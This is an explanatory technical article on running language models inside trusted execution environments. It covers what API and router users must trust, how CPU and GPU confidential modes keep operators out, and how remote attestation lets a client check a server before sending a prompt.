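# Running language models inside trusted execution environments instead of trusting API providers

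## What does a user of a model API have to trust?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Most programs that use one send their text to an inference provider, a company that runs the model and returns answers over an application programming interface (API). Many of these programs go through a router, an intermediary that forwards each request to one of several providers. The text may hold source code, medical notes or passwords, and the sender has few ways to check what these companies do with it.

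A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside. It also lets a remote client check which software is running there. Intel added TEEs to ordinary processors in 2015, and NVIDIA added a comparable mode to its H100 graphics processors (GPUs) in 2022. GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic, so a large model and its users' prompts have since been able to stay inside the protected area while the model runs at usable speed.

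### What the model does with a request

Inference means running a trained model on new input. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy of them and knows how the model's layers fit together can run the model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, the model reads the whole prompt, and the time this takes largely determines how long the user waits for the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, the model produces the answer one token at a time. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in GPU memory so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

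All of this arithmetic works on unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, a branch of cryptography, allows computation on data without decrypting it, but the white paper considers it too immature for inference at this scale. The prompt and weights therefore have to be unencrypted in the same place, and what matters is who controls that place.

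### One request, there and back

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. It offers the model tools such as a command shell, runs the tool calls the model returns, and sends the results with the next request. For this task, the agent builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the developer's message, parts of the repository and descriptions of the tools. It then encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and sends it to a router.

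TLS protects a link between two endpoints, and the router is an endpoint. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes how the router ends the agent's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider. In between, it checks the credential it issued to the client, picks one of its accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and passes the request on. While it handles the request, the router holds the prompt, the tool descriptions, any passwords in the text and later the answer as plain text in its memory. This is how a forwarding server of this kind works, and it doesn't involve breaking any encryption.

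The second session ends at the provider. There a program on an ordinary processor, the CPU, cuts the text into tokens and passes them to the GPU. According to Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford project on private chat with cloud models, the same CPU process also handles the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what then lies unencrypted in the machine's main memory and on the links between its chips: the prompt, the generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights. Several parties may be placed to read them:

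- the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, and whoever runs it
- the host operating system and its administrators
- another customer on the same machine who has gained enough privilege
- anyone with physical access

A user may have to trust more than the company whose name is on the API. Cohere develops models and sells a protected service, and its *Security Model* documentation distinguishes the company that supplies the computers, the software layer that serves the model, the supplier of the weights and the operator of the service. It notes that in a conventional deployment, any of them could access the customer's data.

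The answer returns the same way. The provider encrypts it for the router. The router decrypts it, counts the tokens for billing, and encrypts it again for the agent, which acts on whatever it receives.

### What the user takes on trust

In an ordinary API, the privacy of a prompt depends on policy, which varies between companies. OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to model providers, tells its users that prompts and answers pass through multiple "touchpoints". Its own policy is to keep prompts only if the user opts in or the law on child abuse material requires it, except on certain endpoints, where it or the provider may keep them to prevent abuse. The providers have their own policies, which OpenRouter sorts into tiers. The strictest is zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider doesn't routinely store data after processing the request. In the loosest, the provider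 keeps data for a stated period and may train on it.

The largest developers' terms differ too. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse without giving up zero retention. Users can read these terms and choose among them, but they can't see whether a company follows them, and some companies did not. Moore planted traceable secrets in two million prompts, and *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reported in November that there had been three breaches at providers and that some providers had ignored zero-retention settings. OpenRouter then dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, some of them only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing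 Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

The user has to trust that the provider runs the promised model, with the promised settings, on the prompt it was sent. A smaller model, or a more heavily compressed copy of the promised one, costs less to run and still returns fluent text, so the user can't easily notice the switch. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites audits of third-party APIs that found deceptive claims about which model was answering.

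This assumption is separate from privacy, and a system can keep prompts private without ensuring that the provider runs the computation honestly, or the reverse. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a design that hides prompts from the cloud company but assumes that the company follows the protocol, because customers would leave if they caught it tampering. That seems reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small provider that competes on price. In either case, it depends on someone being able to detect the tampering.

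**Faithful routing.** A user may ask for a certain model from a certain provider and allow a second provider only if the first fails. According to Wang and Tian, a dishonest or badly configured router could return a normal-looking response while substituting a cheaper provider or model, skipping the first choice, hiding that it fell back on the second, or inventing the usage figures behind the bill. The router also writes the logs, so a user who doubts a routing decision can check only the router's own records.

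A user has to trust that the provider's answer arrives unaltered. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is built on the distinction between the answer a provider produces and the answer a client receives through a router. A changed answer misleads someone reading a chat window, but it is more dangerous for a coding agent, because a changed tool call runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Researchers have already caught routers inserting such calls. The problem has become more widespread as the use of routers has grown. Fu and colleagues report that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that the container image of LiteLLM, an open-source router that companies run themselves, has been downloaded over 240 million times.

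**No copying of the weights.** The model's owner makes this last assumption. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes a two-sided problem in which the user should not learn the weights and the provider should not learn the prompt. Keeping the weights from users is easy while a developer serves its own model from its own machines, since users see only tokens. Users may still try to reconstruct the model from many prompts and answers, but *SpliTEE* leaves that attack out of scope, and no hardware isolation would stop it. Protecting the weights becomes harder when they move to someone else's hardware, such as a rented cloud, a small data centre near the users or a customer's own server room. Whoever administers those machines could copy the weights, and a copy cannot be recalled. With open weights, which anyone may download, the owner has nothing to hide, but the user still has to trust that the provider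 loaded the right ones.

### Trusted execution environments

Asad and Grunseid define a TEE by three properties. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have. Integrity means the hardware detects tampering with that memory, such as replacing its contents with an old copy. Attestation means the hardware signs a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded at launch, with a key that the client can trace to the chip's manufacturer. A client that knows which hash to expect can check the signed measurement against it before sending anything.

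Attestation establishes which code is running but, as Xie and colleagues stress, not whether that code is any good. A genuine TEE could run a program that copies every prompt to a log, and its attestation would still be valid. Somebody has to read the program's source code and check that it matches the attested hash. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, and the more software it contains, the more there is to read.

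The two main kinds of TEE differ in how much software they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a region of memory, called an enclave, inside a single application and leave the operating system outside. The client then has less software to trust, but developers usually have to adapt their program to fit. A confidential VM, built with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine with its operating system, so existing software runs with few changes, but the client has to trust everything in that machine. Many writers call any TEE an "enclave", which hides this difference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the same seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in an SGX enclave, in a TDX virtual machine and on a protected GPU, so both kinds can hold a language model. Large models need GPUs, though, and the usual way to protect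 a GPU is to attach it to a confidential VM over an encrypted link.

### Three arrangements

A TEE can stand at different points on the request's path, and its position determines which of the five assumptions it removes.

**Arrangement A** is the ordinary API described above, with or without a router and with no TEE that the client can check.

**Arrangement B** puts the application or the router in a TEE and leaves the model behind an ordinary API. In the router that Xie and colleagues built, the client's encrypted session ends inside the TEE, so the router's operator can schedule requests and charge for them but cannot read or rewrite them. The code that handles the plain text is 851 lines long, short enough for an outsider to check. Wang and Tian's design goes further on routing by letting the client state which providers, models and fallbacks it will accept, and by having the protected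 program sign a record of the route it took.

**Arrangement C** puts the model itself in a TEE, usually a confidential VM with one or more GPUs in confidential mode. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual layout. The client encrypts its prompt to the protected machine, and a gateway may forward the encrypted prompt. A small proxy inside the TEE then decrypts it, and the model server on the GPU answers.

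The table shows who or what must still behave well for each assumption to hold. "Attested code" means software whose measurement the client has checked. In the last row, the owner of the weights checks it instead.

| Assumption | A: ordinary API | B: application or router in a TEE | C: model in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stays private | Router, provider and the provider's host | Provider and its host; chip maker and attested code for the relay | Chip makers, attested code |
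| Honest execution | Provider | Provider | Chip makers, attested code, as far as the measurement covers model and settings |
| Faithful routing | Router | Chip maker, attested code, as far as it fixes the route | The client's own check of the machine it reaches |
| Unaltered answer | Router, provider | Provider; chip maker and attested code for the relay | Chip makers, attested code |
| Weights not copied | Whoever hosts them | Whoever hosts them | Chip makers, attested code, if the weights arrive encrypted |

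Arrangement B is the easiest of the three to overrate, because it provides a real attestation and a real gain in privacy. The protected router decrypts the prompt and sends it to the provider over a normal TLS session. The provider then decrypts it on its own servers, and everything from there on happens as in arrangement A. The attestation covers the router's code and gives no information about the machine behind the API. TLS does confirm that the router has reached the intended company, but it provides no evidence of what the company does next.

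Xie and colleagues explicitly assume an honest provider and an honest model. They count it as an advantage that the provider need not cooperate or even know, which it is for anyone who wants to deploy such a router soon. Wang and Tian likewise leave a compromised provider out of scope, and their signed record uses the token counts the provider reported. Users of an application in a TEE must also still trust the model provider. A company could show its users that its assistant keeps no logs, while the model provider keeps every prompt for a month.

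Arrangement C closes that gap, though how much trust users still need depends on who runs the machine. In Cohere's version, the model's developer runs the service and says customers need not trust either it or the cloud company. They still have to trust the CPU and GPU hardware and firmware, an attestation service run by Intel, the process that builds the software, and their own computer. Phala and NEAR AI sell protected inference as their distinguishing feature, but the market is still small. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day.

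Users can also rent the hardware and run the model themselves. The Stanford group did this on Microsoft's Azure cloud, aiming to trust only the chip makers and the user's own machine. But Azure's virtual machines ran closed-source code that the group could not inspect, so they also had to trust Azure.

Renting hardware works only for weights the user can obtain. For a closed model, arrangement C requires the owner either to run the service itself or to release encrypted weights to a customer's protected machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers the second case. Under its division of roles, the developer who builds an application on the model never receives the owner's keys or the unencrypted weights. OpenAI began testing a service of the first kind with a few customers on 25 November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reported that the service was in alpha and had no published price.

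## How do protected processors and GPUs keep the operator out?

Arrangement C joins two separate protections. Intel or AMD designed the confidential VM on the CPU, NVIDIA designed the confidential mode of the GPUs, and an encrypted channel connects them.

### Inside the CPU

A hypervisor decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses and can normally read that memory. Confidential VMs prevent this by encrypting the memory and limiting how the hypervisor can rearrange it.

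The processor creates a temporary key for each confidential VM. An engine in the CPU's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA's system. The hypervisor never holds the key. Before the hypervisor takes over a processor core, the hardware saves the VM's register contents where the hypervisor can't read them.

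Even if encryption stops a hypervisor from reading a page of memory, the hypervisor might still swap that page with another or restore an old copy, and the VM would keep computing with the wrong data. To prevent this, the hardware has to control the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. Intel and AMD do this differently.

Intel TDX puts a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the VM. The module runs in its own processor mode and keeps the page table for the VM's private memory, so the hypervisor has to call it to add or remove a page. Host software can't read even the encrypted bytes of that memory.

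With AMD SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still manages the page tables, but the CPU checks them against a protected table that records which VM owns each physical page and the page's address in that VM's memory. If the hypervisor's mapping doesn't match the record, the CPU blocks the access. A separate security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys. On many AMD processors, the host can still read the encrypted bytes, though it can't overwrite them.

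AMD's earlier SEV has no such ownership table. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists SEV as the minimum for AMD machines and recommends SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. A provider that advertises only "AMD SEV" may therefore be offering the weaker protection.

TDX and SEV-SNP both let a VM mark some pages as shared. The host can read and write these pages, and so can devices such as disks and network cards, which can't access private memory. Software in the VM has to encrypt whatever it puts in shared pages, normally with TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for storage.

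### Why one protected chip is not enough

A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, whereas a disk can store data that stays encrypted. A confidential VM using an ordinary GPU would therefore have to pass the prompt and weights through shared memory unencrypted. Host administrators could also read the GPU's memory directly through address windows that the GPU opens on PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices.

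A protected GPU attached to an ordinary VM would not keep the operator out. The server program and its tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, run on the CPU, so the operator's hypervisor could read the prompt before any of it reached the GPU. The hypervisor could also copy the GPU driver's encryption keys and decrypt everything that crossed the PCIe link.

NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore works only with a confidential VM. Because the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

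### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

An administrator switches the mode on by setting a flag in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The flag takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory. During startup, each stage checks the next stage's signature, so only firmware signed by NVIDIA can run.

The GPU then closes most of its memory to outside access. NVIDIA calls this part the compute protected region. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used data in this region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside the region. Only the copy engines, which move data in bulk, can carry data across the boundary, and the hardware makes them encrypt whatever leaves. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write a prompt directly to memory the host can read.

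A firewall on the PCIe connection also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it on an H100 by reading the whole register space with about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what all of these registers do, so outsiders can't confirm that they are harmless.

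Technicians can also log in to a server remotely through a separate management controller, even when the main system is off. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode blocks this controller from customer data and lets it read only basic information about the GPU's health. The mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. A developer version of the mode turns the counters back on, and the GPU's attestation shows when that version is in use.

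Next, the driver in the VM opens a secure session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol. The two sides perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets each compute the same secret without sending it. Someone listening on the PCIe link can see the messages but can't work out the secret. The exchange alone doesn't rule out a fake GPU, so the GPU also proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

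The driver and the GPU derive many separate keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 on an H100. Twelve protect the GPU's control and security processors, and the other 32 belong to its eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system each get a separate key for each direction of transfer. The keys disappear when the GPU resets.

The GPU waits for a "ready" signal before it accepts work. Normally the VM sends this signal after checking the GPU's attestation, but users can also set it by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A GPU can therefore be running without anyone having checked its attestation.

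### Moving data and commands to the GPU

The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the VM's private memory, so the VM and GPU exchange data through a staging area in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the data, places it in the buffer and passes its location to the GPU. A copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Data going back takes the same path in reverse.

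*PipeLLM* (2024) points out that the encryption between the driver and the GPU is separate from the CPU's memory encryption. When the driver reads a block of weights from private memory, the CPU decrypts it automatically. The driver then encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU, and the host sees only this second ciphertext.

The cipher, AES-GCM, produces a short authentication tag along with the ciphertext. If someone changes the ciphertext in transit, the receiver computes a different tag and rejects the message. Each side also keeps its own count of messages and uses it when encrypting or decrypting. If an attacker records message 5 and resends it when the GPU expects message 6, the GPU will use 6 in its calculation and the tags won't match.

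This works only if the same key is never used twice with the same count. NVIDIA's software can replace keys before the count runs out, but its August 2025 release notes list modes without that feature, including the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, the H100's generation. In those modes, users have to restart the VM to get new keys.

The driver also has to tell the GPU what to compute, and a tampered command could do as much damage as tampered data. The driver encrypts the contents of each management command and puts them in a queue in shared memory for the GSP, a control processor on the GPU.

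Gu and colleagues found that the queue's headers and position markers remain in plain text. An attacker on the host could therefore watch when commands arrive, and might repeat, skip or reorder some of them. The attacker can't read the commands' contents or write new commands.

Batches of work for the GPU need a more elaborate procedure. Gu and colleagues traced it for the driver that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU:

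1. The driver sends signed but unencrypted setup commands to a second processor on the GPU, the SEC2, which checks the signatures.
2. These commands create 16 launch channels inside the protected region.
3. For each new batch, the driver puts encrypted commands in shared memory.
4. A launch channel copies them into the protected region, decrypts them there and starts them.

The path that matters most for inference is harder to inspect. Prompts and weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed source, so Gu and colleagues could see CUDA collect the right keys and call encryption functions, but had to infer the rest.

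Asad and Grunseid later supplied more direct evidence. They moved 8.25 GiB (gibibytes, each about 1.07 billion bytes) from a B200, a newer Blackwell-generation GPU, to the CPU. During the transfer, they counted 17,505 calls to a decryption function, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. This strongly suggests that CUDA does encrypt bulk data, but it provides little evidence about smaller pieces, such as the settings for each computation.

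Newer hardware can work without bounce buffers. A protocol called TDISP lets a verified GPU read the VM's private memory directly, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid's B200 machine still used them in mid-2026.

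### Connections between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, the server splits each layer across the GPUs, which exchange intermediate results at every layer. These results are computed from the prompt, so they need protection too. They travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode gives one VM all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server, so no other customer shares the links. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs stays encrypted, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to make the mode faster. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Someone who tapped the links or switches could still read or change the data.

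Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. It runs at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The feature arrived later than the chips, and in August 2025 NVIDIA's software supported only one B200 per confidential VM. A user in the same thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked together with encrypted NVLink and the 590 driver.

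The next generation extends this to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Some accounts describe GPU memory as encrypted. Biderman and colleagues write that the H100 encrypts all code and data on the GPU, including its memory, and Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Even NVIDIA's white paper refers in passing to keys that encrypt "GPU memories".

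The H100, a Hopper GPU, computes on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory and relies on a firewall to keep outsiders out. The memory is stacked inside the same package as the GPU, so there are no exposed wires to attach a probe to. NVIDIA considers that sufficient against common physical tools. Gu and colleagues also describe the data in GPU memory as plaintext. They note that opening the package to reach it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

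Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 server card has separate memory chips outside the GPU package and encrypts traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The same notes describe the B200's confidential mode but don't mention memory encryption. The B200 keeps its memory in the package, as the H100 does, so its memory is probably unencrypted too, but NVIDIA doesn't explicitly confirm this. The claim about Vera Rubin's encrypted buses doesn't establish whether its GPU memory is encrypted.

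A remote administrator can't read the memory, whether or not it is encrypted. Encryption would add protection only against someone with physical access and the equipment to get inside the chip package.

### Following the weights and one prompt

Suppose a model's owner stores encrypted weights on a rented server. The VM reads the file through a shared buffer that the operating system uses for disks and networks, then copies the ciphertext into private memory and decrypts it there. The owner releases the key only after checking the machine's attestation. The driver then encrypts the weights for the GPU and sends them through a bounce buffer, and the GPU decrypts them into its protected memory. On an unprotected server, encrypting the file would do little to protect the weights, because the hypervisor could read the key from the VM's memory.

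Suppose the coding agent from the previous section sends a prompt that contains a database password. The prompt arrives encrypted with TLS, and the network card puts the ciphertext in shared memory. The server program in the VM decrypts it, and the tokenizer turns it into numbers, which anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into text. The driver encrypts these numbers and passes them to the GPU, along with encrypted commands to run the model.

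After prefill, the KV cache stays in the GPU's memory, and the GPU selects the first token of the answer. A copy engine encrypts the token's number and places it in a bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it, and the server program converts it to text and sends it back over TLS. Each later token is sent back the same way.

| Where the data is | Who could read or change it with protection off | Who could read or change it with protection on |
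|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on disk | Host administrators, who can take the key from the VM's memory | Nobody can read them; host administrators can delete or damage the file |
| Weights, prompt and answer in the VM's memory | Hypervisor, host administrators, anyone who taps the memory connection | Software in the VM |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Hypervisor, host administrators, anyone who taps the link | Nobody can read the contents; the host can block transfers, and the receiver detects changes |
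| Weights, prompt and KV cache in GPU memory | Host administrators, through the PCIe windows | Software in the VM, GPU firmware |
| NVLink on Hopper | Anyone who taps the links or switches | Anyone who taps the links or switches |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Anyone who taps the links or switches | Nobody outside the GPUs |
| Prompt and answer on the network | Nobody without the TLS keys, which the hypervisor can copy | Nobody without the TLS keys, which stay in the VM |

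The last column assumes that the hardware works as designed. Researchers have found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, including ways to attack the memory itself, and a later section covers them.

### What the user still has to trust

The design removes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the cloud company's administrators from the trusted computing base. The following remain:

- the CPU, its microcode, and either Intel's TDX module or the firmware of AMD's security processor
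- for TDX, an Intel enclave on the host that signs the VM's attestation
- the GPU and NVIDIA's firmware, and on some boards a Microchip controller that checks this firmware at startup
- on eight-GPU Hopper machines, the switches and everyone who can physically reach the links
- everything in the VM, including its startup firmware, operating system, GPU driver, CUDA libraries, tokenizer and server program

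NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers, but not of the GPU firmware or the main CUDA libraries, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how the system works by modifying drivers, intercepting calls and reading patents. A user can check that the firmware carries NVIDIA's signature, but has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

The software in the VM may also let the operator back in. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a confidential VM, with full control over it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is already inside the protected area.

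One system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed a separate check, and it stops the VM's operating system from copying out the application's memory. The administrator can enter the VM without obtaining the keys. Users still have to trust the VM's operating system, which enforces these rules.

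## How does a client check what is running before sending a prompt?

Remote attestation lets a client tell a confidential VM from an ordinary server before sending a prompt. The two look the same from the outside, so an operator could run an ordinary server and claim it is a confidential VM.

### The exchange

The client first generates a nonce, a random number for this one request. Phala, which runs its service on open-source TEE software called dstack, uses 32 random bytes. The client expects the signed report to contain this nonce. Without the nonce, the operator could resend a report that the machine produced before someone changed its software.

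On an Intel machine, the VM passes the nonce to the TDX module, which creates a report containing the nonce and the VM's measurements. An Intel enclave on the host then signs the report, producing what Intel calls a quote. As Schambach and colleagues explain, Intel certifies the enclave's key, so the client can follow a chain of certificates from the quote up to Intel.

The quote contains five measurement registers. One of them, MRTD, covers the firmware with which the VM started. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what came afterwards, including the operating system's kernel, its startup settings and the application. Software can add entries to these four registers but can't reset them. Phala's *Verify Your Application* gives the rule for adding an entry:

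new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the entry)

SHA-384 is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The final value therefore depends on every entry and on their order. The server sends the entries in a separate, unsigned event log. The client starts from zeros, applies the rule to each entry, and accepts the log only if the result matches the value in the quote.

The GPU produces its own report. According to Gu and colleagues, it signs the report with an attestation key derived from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA. The verifier then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report.

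The client, or a service acting for it, has to check:

- both certificate chains, and whether Intel or NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in them
- the nonce
- whether debugging is off, because debug mode can open protected memory to the host
- whether the CPU and GPU firmware is up to date
- whether the measurements match the expected values

A client that checks only for valid signatures can accept a machine it should reject. Intel (2026) gives sample results in the documentation for Trust Authority, its service for checking attestations. In one, the GPUs pass and debugging is off, but the CPU's firmware status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories against it. Intel still signs this result. In another, a GPU has a valid signature, the right nonce and good certificates, but its driver and firmware versions don't match the reference values.

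These checks can be quick. Wang and Tian, who used Amazon's Nitro TEE without a GPU, verified once per session and found that 95% of verifications took less than 5 milliseconds. In Biderman and colleagues' system, the check took two to six seconds at the start of each chat because it covered both a CPU and a GPU and used services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

### Why the report must contain the encryption key

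A valid report proves that a TEE with the expected software exists somewhere, but not that the client is connected to it.

Suppose a dishonest operator runs two machines. Machine A is a genuine TEE with the published software. Machine B is an ordinary server that logs every prompt. The client connects to B and sends a nonce, which B forwards to A. A returns a fresh, valid report, and B passes it to the client. The client accepts the report and encrypts its prompt with B's key, so the operator can read it. B can also forward the prompt to A and return A's answer, so the user notices nothing.

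To prevent this, the software inside A generates a key pair and keeps the private key in the TEE. It puts a hash of the public key into the report data, a 64-byte field that the hardware signs along with the measurements. The client then uses only that public key. B can still forward the report, but it can't decrypt the prompt, and if it substitutes its own public key, the hash won't match the one in the report.

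Some designs put only a nonce into the report data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) classifies these as weak and distinguishes them from robust designs, which also include session-specific data such as the server's TLS certificate.

An ordinary TLS certificate doesn't solve the problem, because the operator owns the domain name and can install a valid certificate on machine B. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a TLS identity and an attestation can both be valid while belonging to different endpoints. It also warns that if a server reuses a key across connections, anyone who steals the key can pose as the attested machine. The paper's system therefore ties the attestation to each connection.

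### Tying the CPU and GPU together

The operator could try the same trick inside the server by pairing a genuine confidential VM with an unprotected GPU and fetching the GPU report from a protected GPU in another rack.

In NEAR AI's developer guide, reproduced on skills.cat, the client checks that the same nonce appears in both reports, which confirms that they were produced for the same request. But the nonce isn't secret, and the operator could forward it to any GPU, so matching nonces alone don't prove that the two chips are in the same machine.

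The software inside the VM can provide better evidence. The GPU driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU it will use, and the VM can request the GPU's report through that driver. If the program that checks this report is part of the VM's measured software, the client can confirm from the CPU's quote that the check takes place. *C8s* (2026), which describes a protected version of Kubernetes, calls the CPU the "trust anchor" for this reason. Its system adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report.

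The GPU driver must also be genuine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot, which loads only signed drivers at startup, because the official driver is the root of trust for attesting the GPU.

Putting a hash of one report inside another also ties the two together. Phala does this on Google Cloud with the CPU's quote and a report from a virtual security chip. There is no finished standard for linking CPU and GPU reports. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, proposes one for machines on Microsoft's Azure. It is meant to confirm that the CPU, VM and GPUs belong together before anyone releases a key to them.

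### How a hash gains meaning

If an operator publishes the hash of its server software but not the software, a client can confirm only that the code hasn't changed. To learn what the code does, someone has to connect the hash to source code that people can read.

To check a hash against published source code, a client needs a reproducible build, which gives the same hash to anyone who compiles the source. Otherwise, compiling the same source twice usually produces slightly different files. Compilers may include the build time, for example, and one changed byte changes the hash. Phala states that dstack's operating system has a reproducible build.

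Sigstore, a public signing service, can sign a record that GitHub's build system produced a particular file from a particular version of the source. Checking that record is easier than rebuilding the software, but users have to trust GitHub's build system.

The measured configuration also has to identify programs precisely. Services often package a program as a container image and refer to it by a name such as "nginx:latest", which may later point to a different image. If the configuration contained only this name, its hash would stay the same even when the program changed. Phala therefore requires the image's own hash, called a digest.

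An operator that lists its approved hashes on its own website could show one list to the public and another to a chosen victim. An append-only log makes this harder because the log's operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or change them without detection. If clients accept only logged hashes, the hash of a special version for one victim has to appear in the log too.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a log for the servers that run its larger AI models. Apple promises to publish each software release within 90 days of logging its hash, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. Phones can therefore start using a release before outside researchers can examine it. If the release turns out to be malicious, the log preserves the evidence, but the servers will already have received users' prompts.

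A measurement also covers only what someone chose to measure. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's Kubernetes service. The service's machines measured only the software they loaded at launch, so two different applications on one machine had the same attestation. In dstack, the operating system adds a hash of the application's configuration to RTMR3 during startup, which lets the client tell applications apart.

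A measurement also doesn't track what happens to a program while it runs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. If an attacker later takes over the program through a bug, the measurement stays the same.

### From an image hash to an encrypted prompt

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to use an open model on a dstack machine. This example follows Phala's procedure, except that it puts the whole service in one VM and uses short, made-up hashes.

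1. A reviewer reads the server's source code, builds the container image and gets the digest 7c1e.
2. The service's configuration file names the image by this digest. The reviewer hashes the file and gets a94b.
3. The reviewer builds dstack's production operating system and calculates its expected measurements, which the table shortens to 52d0.
4. The developer puts a94b and 52d0 on the agent's list of accepted values.
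5. The agent sends a fresh nonce. The server returns a quote, the event log, the configuration file, its public key and the GPU's report.

Now suppose the operator runs the same application but has started the machine with dstack's development operating system, which includes a remote login service for debugging.

| What the agent checks | Production system | Development system |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, revocation, firmware versions | Pass | Pass |
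| Hardware debug flags are off | Pass | Pass |
| Report data matches the nonce and the server's public key | Pass | Pass |
| Event log leads to the RTMR3 value in the quote | Pass | Pass |
| Configuration hash is a94b | Pass | Pass |
| GPU report matches NVIDIA's reference values | Pass | Pass |
| Operating system measurement is 52d0 | Pass | Fail: the value is 9b17 |
| Result | Agent sends the prompt | Agent stops |

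The debug flag doesn't reveal the login service, because the flag describes a hardware setting and the service is ordinary software. Only the operating system's measurement differs. If the agent ignored that measurement, an administrator could log in and read prompts from the VM's memory.

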